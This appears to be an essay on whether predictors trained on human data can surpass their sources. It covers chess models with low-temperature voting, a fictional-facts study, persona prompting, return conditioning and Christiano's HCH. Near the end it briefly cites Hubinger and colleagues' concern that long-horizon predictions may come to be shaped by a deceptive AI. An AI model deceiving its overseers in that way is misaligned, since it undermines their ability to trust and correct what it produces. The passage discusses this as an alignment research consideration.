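If three experts score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the perfect predictor scores 0.6. It exactly meets Cunningham's weak standard but fails the strong one unless all the experts are equally good.

Even over a whole game, a perfect predictor gains nothing from mixing players, because it uses the earlier moves to predict the later ones. Suppose that a game turns on two positions. Player A always gets the first right and the second wrong, Player B does the opposite, and one error loses the game. Both players lose every time. A program that tossed a coin in each position to decide whom to copy would win a quarter of its games. But after a good move in the first position, a perfect predictor would predict A's mistake in the second, because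 only A gets the first right. Its games are a mixture of A's and B's, so it loses every time too.

### Turning the average into a vote

Lowering the temperature changes the result because the model no longer plays each move as often as the experts do. The usual method raises every probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 0.5, for example, this squares the probabilities, so a move that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. As τ approaches zero, the likeliest move takes all the probability. (The formula in Zhang and colleagues' theory section differs slightly but has the same limit.)

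Three hypothetical players each find the best move in a certain position with probability 0.4 and make their favourite mistake with probability 0.6. If their favourite mistakes all differ, the model gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.2. If all three favour the same mistake, that mistake gets 0.6 and the best move still gets 0.4. If only two share a mistake, it ties with the best move at 0.4. The table shows how often the model finds the best move in each case.

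| Temperature | All mistakes differ | Two players share a mistake | All share one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the model does exactly as well as each player in all three cases, as Proposition 1 implies. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays the players' most common move. This is the best move whenever they choose it more often than any single alternative, even if they choose it less than half the time. When the players share a mistake, playing the most common move makes the model worse than any of them.

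Zhang and Malach compare this to a beginner playing in front of an auditorium full of players rated 1000, who shout out their suggestions. If the beginner always plays the loudest suggestion, the players' scattered blunders rarely get chosen, and the beginner can seriously challenge a stronger opponent. Zhang and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that a model beats the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if and only if it beats that expert by always playing the most likely move.

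Small gains of this kind multiply over a long piece of work. If a game contained ten positions like the one above, with the players making different mistakes in each, any one of the three players would get all ten right about once in 9,500 games, while the model near temperature zero would do it every time. People often play each of the model's moves, but they would almost never play the whole sequence. The objection depends on the output following the human distribution, which it doesn't at low temperature, even if the underlying predictor is perfect.

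### Which moves improve

Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of the gain in 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played against the weakest Stockfish setting. For each move it made at temperature 0.001, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. Lowering the temperature raised that chance from 37.8 to 39.95 per cent on average. The increase was small in most positions but exceeded five percentage points in some. This pattern would be expected if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which low-temperature sampling removes.

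Even at temperature 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 played Stockfish's first choice only 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.6 per cent at temperature 1. A vote among weak players removes many of their worst errors, but it doesn't often select the strongest move.

### Mistakes that people share

Even one expert can be enough for transcendence if the expert's errors are random. Zhang and colleagues imagine an expert who usually plays the best move but sometimes picks from all moves at random. The best move is then the most likely one in every position, so a low-temperature copy of this expert plays better than the original. Similarly, psychologists have long known that simple formulas fitted to an expert's judgements often do better than the expert.

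Chess players are not like this imaginary expert. Maia predicts their exact mistake more than a quarter of the time, even when the mistake is as bad as giving away a queen. In those positions the blunder is the move Maia rates most likely, so at temperature zero it plays the blunder every time. Nobody could predict the blunders if people played good moves mixed with random blunders and weaker players just blundered more often, a possibility CSSLab considered. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues give the example of a tempting but wrong pawn move that, according to the models, players stop making at a rating of about 1500. They describe the weakest Maia as a committee of 1100-rated players, who average out their individual mistakes but still blunder a lot.

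Human moves vary enough that a vote could often change which move is played. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the best current predictor, which matches the move a person played 57.1 per cent of the time. (Despite the name, it is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' models.) A copy that always played the predicted move would depart from the person in the other 43 per cent of positions, for better or worse.

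The same condition applies outside chess. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, a forum post, argues for superhuman predictors using Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess an ox's weight at a fair in 1906. The median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The post attributes all of the error to random noise, reasoning that the fair-goers knew oxen and so had no bias. That assumption is reasonable for livestock, but it would be a poor one for an open research problem, where the experts have read the same papers and may have learned the same errors from them.

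### Why the gain runs out

Zhang and colleagues think ChessFormer 1500 failed to exceed its rating cap because better players' moves vary less. They say a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a noisy player rated 2000. To check this, they measured how much moves varied in positions with more than 100 recorded replies. They used normalised entropy, −Σ p log₂ p divided by log₂ of the number of legal moves, where p is the share of players who chose each move. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. The average normalised entropy fell as the rating cap rose, as they had expected.

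This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Entropy measures all disagreement, even between two equally good moves. Most middlegame positions occur only once, so the measurement leaves out much of the play in which players have to find their own moves. Another possible reason for the failure is that a network of this size, playing without seeing the board, can't learn to play much better than 1500 from human games. That would also explain why all three models ended up at around 1500, whatever their cap. Training the same network on much stronger players would help to separate the two explanations. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment with capped ratings in any form.

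*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, another model trained on human games, and tests it against people of many skill levels. All the versions that chose moves without searching ahead, including one that always took the most likely move, did worse the stronger their opponents were, as did Maia. Adding search removed most of this decline.

The evidence on Maia is less consistent. Anderson and colleagues write that every Maia plays above the rating range it was trained on. But a chess blogger's *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance* found that the models trained on players rated around 1100, 1500 and 1900 solved puzzles almost equally well, with performance ratings of 1411, 1434 and 1435. In most positions all the models chose the same move, right or wrong. The blogger also found that the weakest and strongest bots had Lichess ratings within 200 points of each other.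 If the weakest plays at about 1500, the strongest plays at 1700 at most, which is below the players it imitates.

Monroe and colleagues note that earlier researchers reached grandmaster strength without search by training a network on a strong engine's evaluations. Their own design predicts human moves when trained on human games. When they trained it on games that an engine played against itself and combined it with search, it helped the engine Leela Chess Zero beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. So the imitators are probably limited largely by what they can learn from human games, though ChessFormer 1500 may simply have been too small.

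In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, voting added about 450 to 500 points with a rating cap of 1000, about 200 with a cap of 1300, and nothing with a cap of 1500, which is only an average rating. This is discouraging for a plan to predict excellent researchers, which needs gains at the high end of the scale.

Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert couldn't, or that low temperature leads to new abstract reasoning. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* likewise describes the study as a method of extracting what a group of people already knows, which works as long as their errors aren't too closely related.

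### Voting on sentences

At temperature zero, a language model can give a wrong answer even when most writers give the right one, because an answer can be worded in many ways, whereas a chess move has one standard notation. Suppose that 60 per cent of writers answer a question correctly, split equally between four wordings that start with different words, and that the other 40 per cent give the same wrong answer in the same words. Each correct wording has a probability of only 15 per cent, so the model gives the wrong answer. Sharpening the probabilities of whole sequences doesn't solve this by itself, because the correct answer's probability is still divided among four wordings. Adding up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning would solve it, but someone or something has to judge which answers mean the same.

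Zhang and colleagues also tested lower temperatures on several language models, with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters, using questions about short Wikipedia passages. Accuracy improved as the temperature fell, but these questions have short answers, which avoids most of the problem with wording. The test also compares each model only with itself at other temperatures, not with the people who wrote its training text, so it shows that low temperature removes noise from answers but doesn't show transcendence.

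### A world of fictional facts

Voting assumes that all the experts answer the same questions. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls voting skill denoising and distinguishes it from two other ways a model can outperform the people it learned from. In skill selection, the model takes each answer from people who know the subject. In skill generalization, it combines knowledge from several people to answer a question that none of them could answer.

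Abreu and colleagues tested all three on invented facts, so that no model could know the answers from its earlier training. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones. The resulting network has about 25,000 entities, such as people and places, and about 54,500 facts that connect them. Each simulated expert believes some of the true facts. In the first two experiments, each expert also believes false ones, made by swapping in another entity of the same type, such as one country for another. The experts "write" paragraphs of simple sentences that state what they believe. Abreu and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2, on these paragraphs and tested whether it could complete the true facts.

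For denoising, each expert knew a random subset of the facts, and all the subsets were the same size. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model completed over 80 per cent of them correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The vote works with so little knowledge because about 20 experts give the true answer to any question, while the other 80 spread their votes over every other entity of that type. If there were only four false answers, each would also get about 20 votes, and the true answer would no longer have a clear lead.

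This result easily meets the strong standard, since the best expert knows about 20 per cent of the facts. Cunningham's medium standard is the averaged answer, which becomes a vote when answers aren't numbers. A model near temperature zero matches that vote by design. But the model falls short of the super-strong standard, the best person on each question, because at least one of 100 experts nearly always knows any given fact. Denoising can beat the super-strong standard when errors are momentary slips. In the example of three players who make different mistakes, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one of them finds the best move on a given occasion, while the model always finds it. When people are wrong because they believe something false, a vote can at most return an answer that somebody already holds.

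### Taking answers from those who know

Proposition 1 depends on the assumption that every expert is equally likely to supply every answer, and skill selection drops it. This is the specialisation that Cunningham described, and it helps even when people sometimes write outside their own field. Suppose that a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer correctly every time in their own field and 20 per cent of the time in the other's. Each therefore averages 60 per cent across both fields. If each writes 90 per cent of the text in their own field and the other writes the rest, a perfect predictor scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 92 per cent, in either field at temperature 1, without any voting.

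Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat two experts a and b in this way only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where r_a(x) is a's expected score on question x, g(a|x) is a's share of the writing on it, and E is the average over test questions. In words, each expert has to write more on the questions where that expert is better. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If a always scores 1, b always scores 0.5 and a writes 90 per cent of everything, the inequality holds, but the predictor scores 0.95 and loses to a.

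In the experiment, each expert knew either 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, concentrated in certain subjects. A setting called α controlled how closely experts kept to those subjects. At α = 1, an expert stated a fact with a probability equal to their accuracy on that subject. At lower values, experts wrote more about subjects they didn't know. With enough experts and a high enough α, the model became almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts.

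At that level, even a little careless writing can produce more false statements than true ones. If 1,000 experts each know 1 per cent of the subjects completely and nothing about the rest, 10 of them know any given fact and 990 don't. At α = 0.8, the uninformed experts would write something false about it a fifth of the time, which gives 198 false statements against 10 true ones. At α = 0.99, there would be about 10 of each.

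Abreu and colleagues present selection as the solution to shared misconceptions, but their experiment doesn't really test that. They seem to have drawn each expert's false beliefs independently, as before, so the wrong answers still vary and a vote can still remove them. If experts shared a misconception, many of those 198 false statements would give the same wrong answer.

Selection meets the strong standard and can come close to a tie on the super-strong one. This is still useful for research because nobody is a specialist in everything, but it doesn't help with a question that every specialist gets wrong.

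### Questions that no single expert can answer

The last experiment removed false beliefs and used questions that require two facts. In one invented example, an entity called Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, whose head of government is Morrathis Voidstrider. If one expert knows only where Glimmerhold died and another knows only who governs Galadron Abyss, neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, and that fact never appears in the training text.

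Abreu and colleagues trained a larger, billion-parameter model on the single facts and on up to 80,000 two-step facts whose parts belonged to the same expert. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly. On two-step questions that crossed between experts, its accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples and reached 34 per cent with all 80,000. Guessing the most common answer of the right type gives 20 per cent. Rewriting the single facts in more varied language raised the result to 37 per cent, while rewriting the two-step facts made no difference.

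Their theory suggests that the model should combine facts once doing so is simpler than memorising. Memorising takes one entry for each two-step example, while combining takes one for each single fact, plus a fixed overhead. With 80,000 examples and about 54,500 single facts, combining looks simpler unless the overhead is large, but the model still failed on nearly two thirds of the questions. Real networks evidently don't find the simplest solution as reliably as the theory assumes.

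Accuracy rose sharply, to above 60 per cent, when Abreu and colleagues trained the model to write down the intermediate answer first, in this case the place of death. They point out that this turns generalization into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each separate step.

Of the three mechanisms, only generalization can beat the super-strong standard on questions that no expert can answer, and it does so in this small world. That standard was easy to beat here, though, because the experts knew about eleven facts each on average, and any two with the right facts could have answered the question by talking to each other. A team of researchers with five years to work would share what they know in this way. Abreu and colleagues add that their scheme doesn't cover skill discovery.

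The unit distance problem, where an AI applied an idea from another subfield, looks more like a two-step question than a vote. If pure predictors handle two-step questions as the billion-parameter model did, they will often fail to connect two results when they must answer immediately. They should do better when the person they are predicting writes out the intermediate steps.

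## Asking for a better player or a wiser person than the data contain

Voting among experts or choosing between them can't remove a mistake they all make. Another reply to the objection is that the user can ask for an author better than anyone in the data. The best-known version comes from *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (2023), a Dwarkesh Podcast interview in which the host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever disagreed. He said that if the network is smart enough, you can just ask it, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" He saw a good chance that the network could extrapolate how such a person would behave, even if no such person exists.

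Patel asked where the network would get that insight. Sutskever answered that it would come from data about ordinary people. To predict their words well, a network has to learn about the thoughts, feelings and ideas that produce the words. It should then predict what someone with a new combination of traits would do, including someone with far greater mental ability than the rest of us. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

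### What the argument assumes

Premise 1 of the objection is that the model's output follows the human distribution. Sutskever in effect denies this for authors outside the data. Nobody has recorded what such people write, so the model has no frequencies to match, and its output depends on how it generalises.

The output will be better only if the model has learned insight as a quantity that varies between people, and can extrapolate sensibly to more of it than anyone in the data has. In chess, for example, suppose that players rated 1000 find a certain winning move once in 100 games, players rated 1500 once in 10, and players rated 2000 half the time. The odds of finding the move go from 1:99 to 1:9 to 1:1, so they rise about tenfold with every 500 points. A model that learned this pattern and continued it to 2500 would give the move odds of 10:1, or a probability of 91 per cent, without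 any player that good in its data.

This works because the better players in the data already choose the move more often. If players of every strength miss it equally, the model has no trend to extrapolate. Extrapolation can also strengthen an error. OpenAI now says the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, but complexity theorists probably relied on it more than their students did. A model that extrapolated from student to professor to someone wiser still might therefore rely on it even more. To avoid this, the model would need to have learned something about how people come to abandon errors that everyone shares.

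The model must also be able to carry out the wiser person's reasoning. It could predict that a wiser mathematician would find a proof and still be unable to produce that proof.

The user also needs a way to ask for a better author. Given Sutskever's question, a pure predictor will continue with what people tend to write after such a question, which is usually an ordinary writer's guess about a wise person. If the prompt instead attributes the text to the wisest person who ever lived, the text is more likely to be fiction than the work of such a person. This last problem almost disappears in chess because every player has a measured rating, so if asking for a better author works anywhere, it should work there.

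### A chess model's estimate of skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on the text of 16 million Lichess games, one character at a time. The text contained the moves but not the players' ratings. Karvonen wanted to know whether the models had learned to estimate the players' skill anyway, since a good estimate of skill makes the next move easier to predict.

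He used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). A probe on the larger, 50-million-parameter model distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for a probe on the same network with random weights.

Karvonen then averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 games between weak ones, and took the difference. Adding this "skill vector" to the activations during play should make the model continue the game as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should make the model continue as if they were weaker. The table shows the larger model's results against the weakest level of Stockfish over 5,000 games in each setting, with a draw counting as half a win.

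| Start of the game | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

When games started with twenty random moves, adding the vector multiplied the win rate by 2.6, which by the usual rating formula is a gain of about 230 points. From a normal start, the gain was only about 23 points. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like the work of very weak players, so the model predicts more weak moves. To check this, he ran his skill probe on 4,000 games with random starts, and it classified 99.4 per cent as low-skill. The vector therefore seems to restore ability that the model had but wasn't using. Even so, the model did worse after a random start with the vector than after a normal start without it.

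These results show no sign of skill beyond the training data. Karvonen puts the weakest Stockfish level at about 1300, so the model's rating was around 1440 without the vector and 1470 with it, both below the average of 1690 in its training games. He thinks the model gained little from a normal start because it was already being asked, in effect, for better chess than it could play. The results with the vector are also the best from several settings, so they may slightly overstate its effect.

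### Models that take a rating as input

Maia-2, a successor to the Maia bots, takes the players' ratings as an input, in eleven categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above, so a user can ask the same network for a beginner's move or an expert's. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues investigated what changes inside the network when the rating changes in *Playing Dumb* (2026). They collected over a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but switches to the best move at some higher one.

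In these positions, Jiao and colleagues used probes to test for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96 per cent accurate at every rating, so the network represents the threat even when it predicts that a beginner will overlook it. They then retrained only the last layer, which converts activations into moves. At ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. When they retrained the layer only on activations from the highest rating, the share was still 80.0 per cent.

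They had trained a separate last layer for each of 71 concepts, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions that involved other concepts. So the retraining gave the network a way to act on a threat it already represented, rather than simply making it a stronger player.

This is good evidence that Maia-2 has ability it doesn't show at a low rating, but it doesn't show what would happen above the highest rating, because the experiment counts a move as correct only if Maia-2 already finds it at its top setting. Jiao and colleagues also say that their results don't establish that language models use the same mechanism.

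Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, is a better test of what a high rating can achieve. Its designers trained it on 91 million games, chosen so that strong players were about as common as weak ones, and put both players' ratings at the start of each game. Two of the versions tested against people did not use search. One received its opponent's rating as its own, and the other received a rating of 2500 and always played its most likely move. Both still did worse against stronger opponents, and Allie needed search to play evenly with opponents rated 2500.

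So even within the range of the training data, conditioning on a high rating did not enable the network to do the calculation behind a strong player's moves. A grandmaster may think for minutes about a move that the network has to predict in one pass. Written work is easier in this respect because the predicted author can reason in the text, but much of what a brilliant person does before writing is never written down.

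The newest of these models could take a request for a superhuman player. According to Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Maia-3 represents a rating k as a mixture of two learned vectors:

e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), with γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

The strong vector on its own represents a rating of 5000, which no human comes near, and the network was trained only on mixtures of it and the weak vector. A user could enter 3500, well above the best human players, and the formula would still produce an input for the network. Litman tested only ratings from 700 to 2500, which lie within the range of the training games.

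Even so, his results have some bearing on what might happen at still higher ratings. He switched off each of the network's 128 attention heads (the parts that pass information between squares of the board) in turn and measured how much the score of a given move changed. At higher ratings, heads in later layers mattered more. For forks, moves that attack two pieces at once, the average depth increased by 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer, out of eight, and it rose with every step up in rating. The network thus treats skill as a continuous quantity, as Sutskever's argument requires.

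However, the average depth also increased for blunders, so it does not measure good play. The average changed less at higher ratings. For rook forks, going from 700 to 800 changed it by 0.11 of a layer, while going from 2400 to 2500 changed it by only 0.01. If this continues, requesting a rating of 3500 might not change the computation much, though small changes could still affect which move the model chooses.

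Zhang and colleagues found their gains with low temperature alone. A user could combine low temperature with a rating, as one version of Allie did.

### Asking for a high score

A user can also condition on the result instead of the player. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to tasks such as Atari video games. The model predicts the next action from the earlier actions, the situation so far and a desired total score, which researchers call the return. The user asks for a high return to get good play. The model matched or beat the leading methods that also learned only from recorded play.

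Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model does with unlimited data. Let β(a|s) be how often the recorded players take action a in situation s, and let g be the requested score. The model then takes action a with probability

π(a|s, g) = β(a|s) · P(g|s, a) / P(g|s).

Conditioning on a score applies Bayes' rule. The model starts from what the recorded players do and gives more weight to actions that more often preceded the requested score. Conditioning on a score, like conditioning on any other mark, can make an action at most 1/P(g|s) times as likely as before, where P(g|s) is the probability of score g given state s.

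Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the result is close to the requested score under three conditions:

- The recorded players reach that score with probability at least α from every starting situation.
- Actions have predictable effects, apart from a probability of at most ε at each step.
- The request goes down by each reward as the player receives it, so that it always refers to the score still to come.

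If a task has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, the average result falls short of the requested score by at most ε(1/α + 2)H². In a ten-step task, the highest possible score is 10. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and one record in 100 reaches the requested score (α = 0.01), the shortfall is at most about 1. If only one record in 10,000 reaches it, the bound rises to about 100, which guarantees nothing. When effects are fully predictable (ε = 0), the shortfall is zero, however rare the score. Asking for the best score in the data then produces it every time, and that score may be far better than the recorded players usually achieve.

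The best score in the data is still the limit, and a model trained on a finite number of records can fall short of even that. In one of their examples, where nothing is random, learning to make the better choice takes on the order of 10^(H/2) records, where H is the number of steps, so 20 steps take about ten billion. Many research projects involve more than 20 decisions, which puts a method that has to find complete successes in the data at a serious disadvantage. Even with unlimited data, score-conditioned models in general can't combine a good beginning from one record with a good ending from another, as methods that evaluate each step separately can.

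A real network might still generalise from low scores to high ones, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this too. They used records of a point wandering at random across a plane with a goal in the middle. When the score increased gradually towards the goal, the models did well, because even poor records showed which way was better. Then they surrounded the goal with a ring of negative scores. Almost any path that reached the goal also spent time in the ring, so few or no records had a positive total, and the models failed to achieve one. This agrees with the chess example above, in which extrapolation needs a trend that already points towards the right answer.

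### Conditioning on luck

The condition about predictable effects matters because a high score can come from luck. Suppose action A always scores 6, while action B scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. The people in the data choose A and B equally often. The table shows how a perfect predictor responds to different requests.

| Request | Chance of choosing A | Average payoff |
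|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3.5 |
| Exactly 10 | 0% | 1 |
| At least 6 | 91% | 5.5 |
| Exactly 6 | 100% | 6 |

Asking for 10 gives the worst result in the table, worse than making no request. The prediction is correct, because everyone who received 10 had chosen B. But asking for 10 selects only the people who were lucky, and their luck doesn't carry over to the next person who chooses B. Asking for at least 6 works much better because everyone who chose A meets that condition.

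Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, set up the same problem in Connect Four. Their simulated opponent plays perfectly, except that it occasionally fails to block the rightmost column. A player who moves first can always win by playing carefully to the end of the game, or can win quickly by stacking four pieces on the right if the opponent doesn't block. A model conditioned on a quick win is therefore likely to stack its pieces on the right, which usually fails.

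A more modest request doesn't always solve the problem. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the only possible scores are 0 and 1. Suppose one person in ten uses a sound method that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while the other nine use a method that succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Each method accounts for half of the successes, so a predictor conditioned on success uses the sound method half the time. Its success rate is 50 per cent, which is much better than the 18 per cent in the data but still well below the sound method's 90 per cent.

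Conditioning on an acclaimed paper is similar. Suppose most researchers who take on risky projects fail and a few become famous, while careful researchers reliably produce solid work that wins no prizes. Conditioning on a prize then selects researchers who took risks. Hubinger and colleagues' list of requests includes a prize-winning paper, so moving up the list may select for risk-taking as well as ability.

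How much it matters that a paper succeeded by luck depends on what the user wants from it. A proof found by luck is still valid. Advice from a lucky gambler is bad, because the user would have to repeat the gamble. An experimental paper is worse still if the model can't predict which bold experiment would have succeeded. When conditioned on acclaim, it will still describe a success, because acclaimed papers do, but it will have invented the result.

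### Telling a language model that it is an expert

The most common label for quality in everyday use is a prompt such as "You are an expert in mathematics", which researchers call an expert persona. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested such prompts on nine openly available models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The 27 tasks covered factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and included 21,575 questions whose answers a program could check.

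The persona helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best case was Llama-3.1-70B in the role of an expert whose field matched each question, which significantly improved its results in 37 per cent of the tasks and harmed none. Gemma-2-27B did worse in 22 per cent of the tasks and better in half as many when given the role of a very narrow specialist, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation.

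Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models irrelevant personal details, such as a name or a favourite colour. In the worst cases, accuracy dropped by almost 30 percentage points. This measure takes the most harmful of several details for each task, so it exaggerates the typical effect. Even so, a good predictor should hardly change its answer to a physics question because of the writer's favourite colour. Stating a level of education also had inconsistent effects, although a faithful predictor of people should do better as a graduate than as someone with no schooling.

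*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports clearer harm. The study tested twelve personas on six models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, accuracy was 71.6 per cent without a persona, 68.0 per cent with a very short description of an expert and 66.3 per cent with a long one. In one example, a model correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but miscounted the outcomes when told it was an expert in mathematics.

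Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of open questions whose answers another language model marks out of ten. With long personas, scores rose in five of the eight categories, including by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and 0.60 for science and engineering. Scores fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. They attribute the gains to format and tone and say that the science persona adds no factual knowledge.

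In models with extra training on worked reasoning, almost any persona improved the answers in some categories, and an expert in the right field did no better than a random one. Hu and colleagues think the longer prompt itself caused those gains. They also cite earlier work that tried 162 roles and found no reliable benefit. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts with and without expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and likewise concluded that personas mainly change the style of an answer. Roles helped with requests for advice and in medicine and psychology, but plain prompts did better on explanations in finance, law, science and technology.

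These results give little reason to expect better answers from adding a flattering title to a prompt, but they are weak evidence about pure predictors. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested only models with further training, and Hu and colleagues seem to have done the same. Companies train such models to answer competently by default, so the models resemble Karvonen's at the start of a normal game, where raising the estimate of skill had little effect. A base model has no such default, so if a prompt looks like a post from a confused student, it may well predict a confused reply, and evidence of a better author could improve the reply a lot. A fair test would compare the effects of the same labels on a base model and on the chatbot made from it.

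None of these personas was superhuman, either; the most demanding were specialists of a kind that exists. To test Sutskever's claim directly, researchers could train a model on accurately labeled text or games from people below some level of skill, then ask for a level above it. Chess would suit this well. Researchers could cap the ratings, as Zhang and colleagues did, show them to the model during training, and then prompt it with a rating 300 points above the cap. They would have to keep the temperature at 1 so that any gain came from the label.

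Until someone runs such a test, the safest use of a quality label is to stop a model from predicting weaker authors than it can already imitate. Labels that describe how authors worked, such as how they checked their results, should also be less likely to select for luck than labels that describe their success. Either kind can bring out ability that the model wouldn't show when imitating a weaker author. But a label can't supply the thinking behind an author's work, and none of these experiments shows a label raising a model's performance above the best in its training data.

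## Predicting many researchers working together

Even if a user can't get a model to predict a better researcher, they can sample it thousands of times, give each predicted researcher a different part of a problem, and combine the results. Each text might be one an ordinary researcher would write, but the finished work would be more than any one person could produce in a lifetime.

If this reply is right, the numbered objection applies to each text on its own but doesn't limit what a user can build from many texts. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar distinction. They hope a predictor can do "narrowly superhuman" work, meaning superhuman on individual tasks. They say that running many such predictions over long simulated periods would not make the system more intelligent than that. It might still get much more done.

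### What a group adds

Adding researchers raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a key idea, a thousand working independently have a 63 per cent chance of finding it at least once. Each attempt is still no better than one researcher's, and someone has to identify the one that worked. More attempts don't help if the idea is beyond every researcher's ability.

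Extra time lets each step build on the one before. If a proof has fifty steps that each take a day and depend on the previous step, it takes fifty days however many mathematicians work on it. A model that writes faster than people could shorten those days to minutes. Again, no step gets better, and errors accumulate. If each step is right 98 per cent of the time, all fifty are right only 36 per cent of the time.

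Better organization mainly changes which steps are kept. If a reviewer catches nine errors in ten, the first draft of each step is no better, but the error rate per step falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the whole proof comes out right 90 per cent of the time. A manager can also improve a step by giving it to whoever is best at it, but only up to that person's level. A reviewer who shares the author's misconceptions will miss the errors those misconceptions cause, for the same reason that a vote among chess players keeps a mistake that most of them make.

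A group of this kind can therefore solve a problem far too hard for any one member if the problem consists of many steps that a person can take. The group gets stuck if even one necessary step is beyond all its members.

### A person who consults copies of herself

Christiano described an extreme version of such a group in *Humans Consulting HCH*, which he first posted in 2016. A person answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates what she would answer if she could consult the machine herself. In effect, she consults copies of herself, who consult further copies, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

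Suppose she has one hour for each question and can ask her copies ten smaller questions, and each copy also has an hour and can ask ten more. With three layers of copies below her, the group spends 1,111 hours on her question, and with six layers it spends about 1.1 million hours, or more than 500 working years.

Some tasks divide well enough to use all that time. To find contradictions in a 1,000-page report, she could split it into 100 parts of ten pages and have a different copy compare each pair of parts. That takes 4,950 copies, each reading twenty pages. Other copies then combine the findings, and she reads only a short summary. Working alone, she would need about two and a half years for the comparisons. Christiano called HCH "our best precisely specified model" of a person's enlightened judgment, which is roughly what she would conclude if she could think for much longer, though he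 also called it pretty problematic.

A predictor can only approximate HCH. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Christiano's post described how to build the approximation in levels. At level 0, the predictor learns to give the person's unaided answers. At each later level, it learns to predict the person's answers when they can consult the level below. Every level needs its own round of training, so nobody can train the infinitely many levels that HCH would require.

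The main dispute is about whether hard problems divide this way. HCH provides more people, but none of them works for more than an hour or knows more than fits into the messages they receive. A business owner who needs a contract could probably write a good one after studying the relevant law for a year. Defenders of HCH hope that a vast number of copies of her, each working for an hour, would do as well. Critics see no reason to expect that, because a year of study gives her an understanding that she might not be able to pass on in short notes.

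Yudkowsky doesn't see how a large group of people with limited understanding could together reach a great understanding, unless they were in effect carrying out the steps of a powerful AI program that none of them understood. In that case, the group would be as hard to trust as the program. Christiano considers it an empirical question whether a group could reach that level of understanding without carrying out such a program.

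Supporters point to companies and production lines, which divide work among people with great success. These examples show that many problems divide well, but a general method has to divide every problem and all its subproblems. A single subproblem that no person can solve or split further blocks the rest. Companies also employ specialists who have trained for years. A user of a predictor could likewise predict a lawyer for the legal questions instead of another copy of the owner, which answers much of the objection about the contract. Predicting specialists doesn't help with problems that have no specialists yet.

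### Why the results can't go back into the model

Hubinger and colleagues consider predicting groups of researchers because they want each prediction to cover only a short period. The further a prediction runs into the future, the more likely it is that a deceptive AI has come to shape what the model predicts. But they say short predictions greatly reduce competitiveness, because they limit how much research can build on earlier research. They hope to make up for this by dividing the work among many short predictions.

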